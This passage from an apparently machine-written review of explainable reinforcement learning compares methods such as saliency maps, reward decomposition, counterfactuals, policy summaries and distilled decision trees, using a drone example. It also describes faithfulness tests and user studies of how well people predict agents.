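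Using one network, with several outputs that share the lower layers, takes less computation. The extra training need not hurt the controller. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that learning in a simulated highway task was comparable with and without the split. But the split has to exist before training, so adding the bars to a finished controller requires retraining it.

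The bars also depend on the designer's categories. A safety value of −6 might reflect the wind, the zone or another aircraft. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) used a highway simulator whose three components were rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Crashing carried a penalty but had no component of its own, so no bar showed safety. And the values are the network's expectations, which can be badly wrong. The Amidar agent's Q-values were too high in every kind of unfamiliar state that Witty and colleagues tested.

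COViz, a method by Amitai and colleagues, also shows what the alternative action would have led to. It saves the simulator's state, forces the agent to take its second-best action, and then lets it follow its normal policy for a few steps. The viewer sees both futures together, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone. For the drone, the rectangle might continue straight into the zone while the real aircraft turns north.

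This takes extra simulation for every state on the route, seven steps each in the study by Amitai and colleagues, but it can all be done in advance. COViz can also select the most informative pairs of futures by keeping those whose final states differ most in value. The method needs an accurate simulator that can return to a saved state. A seven-step future also leaves out any later consequences. The second-best action is often nearly the same as the best, such as a turn of 40 degrees instead of 45, when the operator wanted to know about a very different action. Amitai and colleagues note that their algorithm could instead accept an action chosen by the user, but they leave that for future work.

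### "What would have changed its mind?"

A counterfactual explanation gives a condition under which the controller would have acted differently, for example "the drone would have flown straight on if the wind had been below 5 metres per second". If the controller receives the wind speed as a number, a program can find this condition by lowering the number until the action changes. Because the program tests the controller itself, the statement is true of the controller, provided the altered state could really occur.

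A camera image contains no number for the wind or the shoreline that could be changed. Druce and colleagues give the example of a vision system that misses a pedestrian. It might be useful to explain that the system would have detected the person in brighter clothing, but its input consists of pixels, and brightening some of them is not the same as changing someone's clothes. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, make the same objection to saliency maps. Blurring or masking creates a picture that the game could never produce, and we may learn little about the game from the network's response to it.

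The remedy is to edit the simulated world and let the simulator redraw the picture, as in the Amidar tests. Even then, an edit can change more than intended. Moving the drone away from the zone, for instance, also changes its distance from the target. Atrey and colleagues call such edits "fat-hand" and give the example of moving the player to a new position.

Druce and colleagues trained a separate causal model of their agent. The model predicts the agent's action from conditions that a person can name, and it was trained on many edited situations. Their display for the strategy game StarCraft II, called CAMEL, shows a replay with a grid over it and a timeline of the agent's actions. Clicking on an action shows the conditions behind it. In one example, the agent attacked a square because of the number of enemies in the top half of the map and the health of its own marines. The agent was too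 complex to explain in real time, so players studied the display between games.

Such a model's explanations can include only conditions that its designers put on the list. If the shoreline is missing from the list, the model may explain the drone's turns using something else that tends to occur near shorelines.

Even a perfect causal model doesn't settle what to tell the operator. The drone might also have flown straight on if the zone had been 300 metres farther away, if the battery had been at 10%, or if the wind had been slightly weaker and the zone slightly farther off. All of these can be true at once. Druce and colleagues compare the problem to a classic puzzle about causes, in which flowers die because nobody waters them. The flowers would have survived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, yet people blame only the gardener.

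People choose between the two easily because they know whose job it is to water flowers. A program needs a rule for ranking counterfactuals, and the obvious rules give different rankings. Which change is smallest depends on the units, because 1 metre per second of wind and 100 metres of distance have no common scale. The most likely change may be one the operator already expects. Which change is most useful depends on the decision, since a battery condition matters when planning a route and a wind condition matters when the forecast is bad. Conditions can also strengthen or cancel one another, so a list of single changes may leave out the combination that matters. Druce and colleagues described automatic ranking as an open research problem. Until someone solves it, it seems safer to let operators ask about the conditions they expect to meet.

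The **action influence models** in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) shorten the list by explaining actions through their purpose. A person first draws a graph of which variables affect which others, and through which action. The graph for their StarCraft II example has nine variables and four actions. Building supply depots raises the number of depots, which, together with barracks, allow the agent to train more soldiers. Soldiers destroy enemy units and buildings, which earns the reward.

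The program then uses regression on the agent's recorded experience to learn an equation for each link. To answer "why build supply depots?", it follows the chain from the action to the reward and reports only the two ends. To answer "why not build barracks?", it works out a second chain for the barracks and reports only the differences between the two chains. In the worked example, the agent has one depot and the counterfactual calculation gives three, while the other values shown are the same. The program answers that the agent prefers to build depots because it needs more of them, and that its goal is to destroy units and buildings.

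Fitting the equations is fast. It took less than four seconds for 100 episodes in all six of the tasks that Madumal and colleagues tried. Drawing the graph takes human effort, though, and the method works poorly with continuous actions such as throttle settings. Their model correctly predicted the next action about 95% of the time in StarCraft II, but no more than 57% of the time for a two-legged walker with continuous controls.

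A deeper weakness is that the graph describes the game, not the network. The method assumes that the agent acts to reach the goals at the end of the chain. An agent that had memorised when to build depots, like the agent that memorised Amidar, would receive the same sensible explanation. Madumal and colleagues say openly that their model is meant to approximate how actions affect the environment. An operator can learn from it why building depots is a good idea, but may mistake that for the agent's reason for building them.

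### "What does it do in general?"

An operator who is deciding whether to use the drone next week cannot watch hundreds of flights. A policy summary picks out a few clips that are worth watching. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, describe and extend, selects them by importance:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

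A state is important if its worst action is worth much less than its best. Just short of the no-fly zone, the drone's two options are worth 14.3 and −32, so the importance is the difference, 46.3. In open air with two moves to go, flying straight is worth 17 and a detour that adds one move is worth 14.3. The importance is only 2.7, so the summary will leave that stretch out.

The algorithm runs the controller in simulation and keeps clips of the most important moments, replacing the least important clip when a more important moment occurs. In the original experiments, it ran 50 simulations and kept five clips of 40 steps, each ending 10 steps after the key moment. All five clips might show the same kind of emergency. To leave room for less dramatic situations, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new moment with the most similar clip and replaces that clip if the new moment is more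 important.

This takes little extra computation, because the controller has to compute its Q-values anyway. But the method also relies on those Q-values to measure importance. If the network assigns the same value to entering the zone and avoiding it, the summary will skip the moment the operator needed to see. The formula also depends on the worst action available, so if the drone can always dive into the ground, every state looks important. The clips are also limited to conditions in the simulation, so if it has no fog, they won't show how the controller behaves in fog.

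Clips show what the controller does but not why, so Huber and colleagues overlay them with saliency maps. The method starts with the chosen action's Q-value and divides it among the neurons of each layer, working backwards to the pixels. Between the convolutional layers, which process the image, their version follows only the largest contributor, so the map highlights a few spots instead of half the screen.

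**Imitation by a decision tree.** A written rule covers more situations than five clips. The usual way to get one is to run the controller, record each state and the action it took, and fit a decision tree that predicts the action from the state. Saulières lists 17 works that use trees to imitate a policy, more than for any other readable form of imitation.

A full decision tree can be as hard to read as the network, so its size needs a limit. In *Distal Explanations for Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Madumal, Sonenberg and colleagues (2020) allow no more end points than there are actions, and report that this hardly reduces the accuracy of the tree's predictions. For a drone with three actions, the result might be: "If the zone is less than 200 metres ahead, turn north. Otherwise, if the battery is below 15%, return to base. Otherwise, head for the target."

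The tree also provides counterfactuals. For each condition that led to the action, the program moves the state just past the threshold and checks which action the tree then selects. For example, when a drone with a full battery turns north 150 metres from the zone, the counterfactual is that it would have headed for the target if the zone had been more than 200 metres ahead.

Such a small tree has room for only one set of conditions per action. If the drone turns north for two different reasons, the tree will leave one out. Even a tree that predicts 95% of single moves correctly will predict all 40 moves of a flight correctly only about 13% of the time, if its errors are independent. It will probably be least accurate in rare situations, because they make up the least of the recorded data. A tree also needs named inputs that operators understand, because a split on the brightness of pixel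 3,041 would not tell them why the drone turned.

### "What does it expect next?"

Someone who shares a task with the controller may care less about its reasons than about its next few moves. A similar moment from training can show them, by playing the video of what the agent did then. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with three other kinds of explanation for agents playing Ms. Pac-Man. The viewer needs no technical knowledge, but someone must have kept the training records. The search also returns the most similar moment it finds, even if that moment is not very similar. In fog, the drone's operator might get a video of a grey but clear day, in which everything goes well. A measure of distance from the training data could warn the operator that the match is poor. Druce, Harradon and Tittle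 (2021) put such a measure on a display for operators in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

A second method forecasts the reward at each time step. The drone's value of 14.3 for turning north combines two ordinary moves and the arrival at the target, which a forecast would show separately as −1, −1 and +20. With discounting, these add up to −1 − 0.9 + 16.2 = 14.3. An operator cannot tell from a single Q-value whether to expect a modest reward soon or a large one much later, and needs to know when the drone's battery is low. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes this method. The method can also forecast the chance of an event, such as entering the zone, at each time step, and can be combined with reward decomposition to show when each kind of reward should arrive.

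Towers and colleagues tested a forecast of this type that covers the next 40 steps in a chart and a written description. Their participants identified the agent's goal more often from the videos (53%) and the forecasts (35%) than from SARFA maps (23%). Guessing would give 25%. A forecast gives no reasons, and it is only as accurate as the network's expectations. The viewer must also know what the designer rewarded, because a row of small positive numbers looks much the same whatever they are for.

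Madumal and colleagues collected 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents from 30 people and found that many mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, such as building barracks in order to train soldiers. They therefore trained a recurrent network, which is suited to sequences, to predict the later action. Their program can then explain that the agent does one thing because it enables another. If the prediction is right, an operator learns both why the agent is acting and what it will do next.

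**World models.** Some controllers, called model-based, learn a *world model*, a network that predicts how the surroundings will change after each action, and use it for training. The same network can show an operator the predicted surroundings after turning north, or after flying straight on instead.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) describe a system for users who wish the agent had acted differently. It shows them what the world should have looked like for the agent to do so. The system has a forward model, which predicts the result of an action, and a reverse model, which predicts the previous scene from the present one and the action that led to it. The reverse model is trained on the same experience as the forward model, but in reverse order. The user names the preferred action, the forward model predicts its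 result, and the reverse model uses that prediction to produce a picture of the scene that should have come before.

In one example, a robot does not respond to a pallet as the user expects because the pallet is the wrong colour. A picture of the expected pallet shows the user how to change the real one. This kind of explanation helps someone who can change the surroundings but cannot retrain the robot. A drone operator cannot move the coast but could choose a different launch site.

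The method needs a model-based controller and a second network, which in the reported experiment was as large as the world model, at 25 million parameters. The reverse network learns to reconstruct earlier scenes accurately, but its training doesn't test whether the policy would choose the preferred action in the scene it generates. Running the policy on that scene would be a simple way to check.

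### Putting the answer into words

All these methods produce charts, pictures or numbers, and the operator has to know which method to ask for. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which language models make that choice. The operator types a question in ordinary language, one model picks the explanation method that fits, and another puts the result into words. Three more write, check and repair the code for counterfactuals. The operator can also ask new kinds of questions, such as "what if it had flown more cautiously?", because the models can turn such a description into a policy that a simulator can run.

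Earlier text explanations used fixed templates, so they could answer only questions someone had foreseen. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) replaces part of the template system with a language model that interprets questions about a policy. The paper cites evidence that people prefer text to graphics regardless of their expertise, but that text can lead them to over-rely on AI.

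A language model that puts a reward decomposition into words can add reasons that the decomposition doesn't contain. The drone's chart supports the statement that the detour scores 5 points better on safety, but a language model might write that the drone turned north "because the wind was pushing it towards the zone". The chart contains nothing about wind, even though this sounds like a better explanation. The operator cannot tell from the sentence which part came from the controller and which part the language model added. Showing the chart beside the sentence would help, and so would automatic checks. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) compares language models' explanations with the results of model checking, which works out mathematically what a system can do.

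A language model that sees only the drone's path, and has no explanation method to draw on, can only guess why the drone took it. Such a model would very likely have said that the Amidar agent turned west to avoid the enemy.

The table sets out what each method requires and how it can mislead.

| Operator's question | Method | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was it looking at? | Gradient map | Access to the network | Misses the effect of large changes |
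| | Perturbation map | Many runs of the network per image | Depends on the mask; highlights things unrelated to the action |
| | SARFA | A value for every action | Depends on the scale of the rewards |
| Why this and not that? | Reward decomposition | A reward split into parts before training | Shows only the designer's categories |
| | COViz | A simulator that can return to a saved state | Hides later consequences |
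| What would have changed its mind? | Counterfactual search | Inputs or a simulator that people can edit | Offers many true answers, few of them useful |
| | Causal model of the agent | A list of conditions and many edited situations | Leaves out conditions that are not on the list |
| | Action influence model | A hand-drawn graph of the task | Gives good reasons for an action that the agent may not have |
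| What does it do in general? | HIGHLIGHTS | Q-values and a simulator | Skips dangers that the network does not recognise |
| | Imitating decision tree | Recorded behaviour and named inputs | Simplifies, especially in rare situations |
| What does it expect next? | Similar training episode | Training records | Returns a match even when nothing is similar |
| | Reward forecast | A network trained to predict rewards step by step | Repeats the network's own errors |
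| | Forward and reverse world models | A model-based controller; a second network for the reverse | May draw a scene in which the policy would still act differently |

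## Checking that the explanation is true of the controller

Any of these methods can produce an explanation that looks right but is false. People tend to judge an explanation by what they would have done themselves, so an operator who would have watched the no-fly zone is likely to believe a saliency map that highlights it. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) reports an extreme case from image classification, in which the output of some saliency methods looked strikingly similar to that of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without using the network.

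A false explanation can lead people to trust a bad system or reject a good one. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should therefore check an explanation's faithfulness before assessing anything else about it. They point out that developers can do this without recruiting users.

To check an explanation, a tester uses it to predict how the controller will respond to a change in the environment, then makes that change and compares the response with the prediction. If the drone uses the shoreline to locate the zone, hiding the shoreline should change its route, but altering the map coordinates should not. The tester should write the prediction down before the test, because it is easy to make an explanation fit almost any behaviour afterwards.

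### Three claims about Atari agents

Researchers have often skipped this check. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and collected 46 claims that used saliency maps as evidence about deep RL agents. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

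Atrey and colleagues recommend a fixed form for such claims, stating which objects are salient, what this implies the agent has learned to recognise, and how the agent behaves as a result. They put three claims into this form and tested them by editing the state of the running game.

The first came from Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. The map highlights a tunnel through the wall, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should follow the tunnel when it moves. But when the researchers shifted the wall sideways, the highlight weakened on the left and strengthened on the right, and mirroring the scene did not mirror the map. The map is therefore poor evidence of a general skill at aiming at tunnels. The agent may still aim at some tunnels, because the researchers measured the highlight and not the shots.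 Counting how often the ball went through the moved tunnel would have been a more direct test.

In Amidar, the map often highlights the displayed score as strongly as the player. The agent might be using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers changed the displayed number in four ways, for example by replacing it with a random one every 5 to 20 steps. The agent earned less reward, to varying degrees, usually because it died early, so the displayed score did affect how it played. But the highlight on the score hardly changed, even when performance collapsed, so an operator watching the map would have had no warning.

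Enemies close to the player also seemed to be highlighted more strongly, which suggested that the agent was monitoring them. Over 1,000 frames of normal play, one of the five enemies showed a statistically significant correlation of −0.275 between its distance and its saliency. When the researchers moved that enemy closer or farther away themselves, the correlation shrank to −0.028. A tester who had only watched normal play might therefore have believed that the agent was monitoring nearby enemies.

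Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them.

### The right objects for the wrong reason

Deep RL agents playing Pong rely on the opponent's paddle, but saliency maps did not reveal this because they also highlighted the ball. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a clue to this in the readable decision tree that their SCoBots use to choose actions. The tree compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

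The researchers then found that the opponent's paddle tracks the ball so closely that their heights had a correlation of 0.996 over 100,000 frames of random play. Following the ball and following the opponent's paddle therefore lead to almost the same moves in a normal game.

To separate the two rules, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. Both the deep agents and the SCoBots dropped to the level of random play. SCoBots that never received the opponent's position played well in both versions, which suggests that the drop did not happen because the game is too hard without seeing the opponent. It is also less likely that the agents were confused only because they had never seen a picture without the paddle, since they also lost to the lazy enemy, whose paddle stays visible.

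Blüml and colleagues write that altering the environment is the only way to expose such shortcuts explicitly. In this case, however, a readable policy exposed one first, though only in the SCoBots, and the altered game was needed to show that the deep agents shared it. A more exact test would draw the opponent's paddle 20 pixels too high while leaving the ball's path unchanged. If the agent follows the paddle, its own paddle should also end up too high. That error would be harder to attribute to another cause than a general collapse in performance.

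The opponent's paddle does affect the agent's choices, so the Pong map was not exactly false, but a viewer would naturally draw the wrong conclusion from it.

### Scrambling the network

Another test checks the explanation method itself and needs no changes to the environment. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* compares a trained network's maps with those of an untrained network with the same structure but random weights. If the maps look alike, they cannot show what the trained network learned.

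Huber and colleagues applied a version of this test to DQN agents for four Atari games, using 1,000 states from each. They randomised the network layer by layer, starting with the output layer, and compared the maps from five perturbation methods. Most of the maps changed considerably, but those from Greydanus and colleagues' blurring method changed little when the output layer was randomised, although this layer has the greatest influence on the agent's decision. This happened because the method's formula combines changes in the scores of all the actions. Counting only the chosen action made the maps much more sensitive to the weights, while replacing the blur with black made little difference.

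A method that passes this test may still mislead. For example, the Pong maps could change completely when random weights replace the trained ones and still give viewers the wrong idea about the trained agent.

Huber and colleagues also tested whether the highlighted pixels were enough to restore the agent's original decision. They started with a fully masked image, uncovered the most important pixels first, and measured how quickly the agent's preference for its original action returned. SARFA beat randomly generated maps in all four games when the mask was black, but when the mask was random noise, the randomly generated maps beat every method in Frostbite and Space Invaders by small margins.

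Measures of faithfulness can even rank two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Two common measures are *sufficiency*, which keeps only the highlighted inputs, and *comprehensiveness*, which removes them. Suppose the drone can locate the zone from either the shoreline or a radio beacon, and a wind reading makes it more confident about turning north:

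| What the network receives | Confidence in turning north |
|---|---|
| Shoreline, beacon and wind | 0.9 |
| Shoreline only | 0.7 |
| Beacon and wind, no shoreline | 0.9 |
| Wind only | 0.3 |
| Shoreline and beacon, no wind | 0.7 |

One explanation highlights the shoreline and another the wind. The shoreline explanation scores better on sufficiency, because confidence falls by only 0.2 when the shoreline alone is kept, against 0.6 for the wind. The wind explanation scores better on comprehensiveness, because removing the wind lowers confidence by 0.2, while removing the shoreline has no effect on it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of measure has to be justified by the setting. An operator worried about fog should care about the removal test, since fog removes the shoreline. The lack of any drop in confidence would be reassuring here, provided the beacon keeps working.

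All these measures apply to a single decision, but a small change in one action can have large effects later. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) tests explanations of robot policies by replacing the inputs ranked most important and rerunning the whole task from the same starting point. On a measure of how much this reduces success, its own rankings scored 0.81, compared with 0.67 for rankings based on the immediate change in action and 0.28 for random rankings. The immediate change is therefore informative, but it misses some of what the task depends on.

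### A no-fly zone that may never have moved

Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, trained a DQN controller on a task much like the drone's. An aircraft crosses a grid of 40 by 40 nautical miles from (20, 39) to (20, 0), with a circular no-fly zone of radius 5 miles in its way. At each step the controller turns the aircraft 5 degrees left or right, or keeps its heading. The controller's six inputs are the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance to the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre.

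The explanation is a gradient map drawn as a bar chart, with one bar for each number. In a sample flight of about 315 steps, the bars for the zone's coordinates are highest at steps 150 to 200, as the aircraft passes the zone. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as heightened awareness of the restricted area.

But Mehmeti and colleagues describe the zone as centred on (20, 20) and mention no other position. If the zone never moved during training, the network had no data on how to respond to one elsewhere. It could have learned a fixed detour based on the aircraft's own position. This objection is an inference from their published description, not one of their findings.

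The arithmetic shows why the bars could be high anyway. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the zone's x-coordinate by a weight *w* and adds a constant *b*, along with its other inputs. While the coordinate is always 20, many pairs of *w* and *b* give exactly the same result:

| *w* | *b* | Result with the zone at 20 | Size of the gradient | Result with the zone at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
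| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.1 | 4 | 2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

All three neurons behave identically throughout training, so the rewards cannot favour one over another. But they have different gradients and respond differently when the zone moves. The height of the bar would depend partly on the network's random initial weights. The peak near the zone isn't conclusive either, because the gradient also depends on which neurons are active, and that changes as the aircraft moves.

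Moving the zone would show whether the chart is right. Suppose the usual route passes west of the zone at *x* = 14. The tester freezes the network, moves the zone's centre to (15, 20), enters the new coordinates and flies the aircraft again. The old route now runs straight through the zone. If the network uses the coordinates as the chart suggests, the aircraft should swing farther west or pass on the east side. If it flies the old route, the coordinates did not affect its path. If it changes course but still enters the zone, the coordinates affect the path but not in a way that avoids the zone.

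The tester should repeat this with several zone positions and starting headings. Training a second network with a zone that moves between flights would show whether the task can be learned at all. The result matters because airspace restrictions change, and an air traffic controller who believed the chart might think entering the new coordinates was enough.

### What 95% agreement can hide

The usual measure of a decision tree's faithfulness to the controller it imitates is how often the two choose the same action. Suppose a tester records 10,000 of the drone's moves, 200 of them close to the zone in fog, and the tree agrees with the network on 9,500. The 500 disagreements could include all 200 of the foggy moves, which are the dangerous ones. The tree would then match the network on about 97% of the other moves but on none of the dangerous ones. Even a tree with 99% agreement could fail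 to match the network on half of the foggy moves.

The tester therefore needs to measure disagreement in fog separately. A random sample of 200 moves would contain only about four foggy ones. To be 95% confident that the tree disagrees on fewer than 5% of foggy moves, the tester needs about 60 of them with no disagreements, ideally from different flights because neighbouring moves are similar. A random sample would need about 3,000 moves to include that many, so simulating fog is quicker.

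Some disagreements also matter more than others. Entering the zone is far worse than taking an unnecessary detour in open air. *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) uses the controller's value estimates to measure how much worse the imitation's actions are than the controller's. This helps as long as the estimates are also accurate in the rare states.

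An imitation can agree with the controller on most moves and still do the task badly. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), a simple statistical model agreed with a PPO agent on 82.9% of moves in Ms. Pac-Man but played badly. A decision tree that agreed with a DQN agent on only 54.7% of moves in Road Runner played very well. The tree may be worth using as a controller, but it is a poor explanation of the DQN agent.

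Letting the imitation control the system can reveal errors that don't appear when it is tested on recorded states. The tree in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) closely matched a pendulum-balancing controller when both received the same recorded states. When the tree controlled the pendulum itself, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, while the original controller pushed smoothly.

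In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) distilled the networks controlling simulated teams of five to seven drones into decision trees. The trees agreed with the networks on an average of 97.9% of moves in 20,000 held-out examples. A model checker then calculated a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees. Because the trees and networks disagreed on about 2% of moves, this figure might not have applied to the networks, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks. The results for the safety properties differed from the model checker's by less than 0.6 percentage points. This is good evidence about collisions in that simulation. The trees are less useful as explanations for an operator, because even the smaller ones have about 1,800 decision points per drone.

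### Do people notice a false explanation?

In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how errors in an explanation affect the people who use it. They did not study RL controllers. A simulated AI sorted wavy curves into two classes, depending on whether a short stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. The 200 online participants saw the curves with a heatmap marking the stretch that supposedly decided the class. For different groups, the heatmap covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true stretch, and the rest of the highlight fell to one side of it.

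Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for another 20 without it. Guessing would give 50%.

| Overlap with the true stretch | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 85% | 62.5% | – |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

Predictions were clearly worse when the heatmap had 70% or 55% overlap with the correct one than when it was fully correct. The difference between 100% and 85% overlap was inconclusive. With 70% overlap or less, nobody got more than 75% of the answers right. Even a fully correct heatmap did not guarantee understanding. Of the 51 people who had one, 23 got at least 80% of the answers right, and many of the others scored close to chance.

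An operator may do better than these participants, who had no knowledge of the subject to help them spot a misplaced highlight. Familiarity could also make a false explanation more convincing, as it does with the Pong map. The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so it can't show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. But more than a third of the people with the least accurate heatmaps believed they understood the AI, while their group did little better than chance. So asking operators whether an explanation makes sense can't replace testing it on the controller.

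## Testing whether people can predict the controller better

A true explanation is useless to an operator who cannot use it to predict what the drone will do. Researchers test whether people have understood an explanation by asking them questions about the controller and counting the correct answers.

Researchers mainly use two tests. In a *next-action* test, participants see a situation and predict what the controller will do, for example whether a drone 300 metres from the no-fly zone will turn north, turn south or fly straight on. In a *goal-identification* test, they identify what the controller is trying to achieve, such as arriving quickly or saving its battery. The researchers know the correct goal because they chose the controller's rewards.

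People can pass a test of the controller's goals and fail a test of its next action. For example, an operator may know that the drone saves its battery but not which side of the zone it will pass. Towers and colleagues argue for testing goals, because training maximises an agent's total reward over time rather than the reward for its next action. People also seem to look for goals on their own. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analyses 363 explanations by people who were learning how a robot behaves. Most often, they were trying to infer the rewards and costs behind its choices. This seemed to help them learn the policy, although people who reason this way may simply be better at prediction.

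### What a score has to beat

With three possible moves, random guessing gets a third of the answers right. But if the drone flies straight on in 80% of the test situations, an operator who always answers "straight on" will score 80% without knowing when it turns. The tester can prevent this by choosing situations in which each move is equally common.

People can score above the guessing level without an explanation, because they know how they would fly the drone and a good controller often does the same. A second group therefore has to take the test after watching the same flights without explanations. If both groups score 75%, the explanations did not improve people's predictions. The group without explanations may even score below the guessing level when the controller does something people would not expect. Explanations could help most in those situations.

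The tester also has to decide whether participants can see the explanation while they answer. An open-book test is fair for operators who approve routes with the display in front of them, but those who plan next week's missions will have to apply what they remember to new situations. *ReShap* (2026) describes an extreme open-book test, in which participants receive a readable policy and work out the agent's action from it by hand. A high score shows that participants can follow the policy's rules, but they might not be able to predict the agent's actions without seeing the rules.

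### Early studies of the next action

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) built a small strategy game to make prediction easy to measure. The agent controls a tank in the middle of four quadrants and must attack something in one of them, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The 124 participants, none of whom had studied AI, saw saliency maps, reward bars, both or neither. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted the attack, watched it, and then received the explanation, so an explanation could help them predict only later decisions.

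No group predicted the agent consistently better than the others, and no group improved during the session. At four decisions, at least 75% of the control group were right without any explanation. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. At three more, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. One control participant had correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

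After the last decision, participants described in writing how the agent made its choices, and the researchers marked the descriptions against a list of concepts. Only the group with both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group. Part of the difference may come from the marking, because one of the basic concepts was that the agent maximises its score, and the tutorial had introduced the reward bars as the agent's prediction of its future score. Of the 46 people who mentioned this concept, 36 had seen the bars.

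Eight people, all of whom had seen the reward bars, noticed that the agent's Q-values included large penalties for damaging its allies, even when it was attacking an enemy. This was a real flaw. The agent had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its estimates still included the penalties for those mistakes. The bars helped a few people find a fault, although they did not make the group reliably better at predicting the next attack.

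Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) later summarised this work in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process* and suggested that people might struggle to form a coherent model of an agent that has no coherent model itself. The team therefore built an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of a StarCraft II game, and displayed its possible futures as a tree. Eleven students who saw the tree made 48 statements based on the explanation, while 11 who saw only the immediate options made 20. These counts measure how much people used the explanation, not whether they were right, and they include complaints that it was confusing.

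The team had more success when it changed what people did with the explanations. It adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s. Participants wrote down what they thought should happen, watched what did happen, explained why, and suggested improvements. In a controlled experiment, people who followed this procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who did not. The first group also found significantly more of the ten known flaws, and more of its reports were correct. Both groups had the same explanations, so the gain came from the procedure. A training course for drone operators could use the procedure with any explanation method.

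Madumal and colleagues found a clearer gain in prediction. They divided 120 people on Mechanical Turk equally among four groups, who all watched five short clips of a StarCraft II agent. Three groups could also ask why the agent did something, or why it did not do something else. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each. A correct answer earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, so answering "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

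The group without explanations averaged 8.53, and the group with explanations from the action influence model averaged 10.90 (*p* = 0.006). If "I don't know" earns nothing, these averages equal about 4.2 and 5.5 correct answers out of eight. The group with explanations from a more detailed version of the model averaged 10.20, which was not significantly better than no explanation. The group whose explanations only named the relevant variables averaged 8.97.

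Participants could answer half of the questions from a chain of causes they had already seen, but had to combine chains for the other half. They scored only slightly lower when they had to combine chains, so they could apply what they had learned to new cases. But because the action influence model describes the game and not the network, participants may have learned only how to play StarCraft II sensibly, which would not help them predict an agent with a hidden flaw. Their trust did not increase significantly, even though their predictions improved.

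### Choosing the right moments to show

Routine flights show an operator few of the moments that reveal a drone's goal. Huber and colleagues tested how much the choice of moments matters, using three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One received the normal game rewards, one received rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched five clips of each agent and chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy. Some participants saw randomly chosen clips and others saw clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Half of each group also saw saliency maps. The random clips without maps served as a baseline because they show ordinary play.

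People earned points for correct objects and lost points for wrong ones. Without saliency maps, they scored 1.5 on average with random clips and 2.5 with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. With maps, the averages were 0.73 and 2.55. The choice of clips made a significant difference in both cases, but adding maps did not. People also had to choose the better player from each of the three possible pairs of agents. Without maps, they were right an average of 1.63 times out of three with random clips, little better than the 1.5 expected from guessing, and 2.1 times with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips.

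The maps did help more people notice that the agents paid attention mainly to the area around Pac-Man. People with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips also described the strategies somewhat better when they had maps, though this difference was not quite statistically significant. Maps show where an agent's attention is focused, which doesn't help much in identifying its goal.

### Four goals in Ms. Pac-Man

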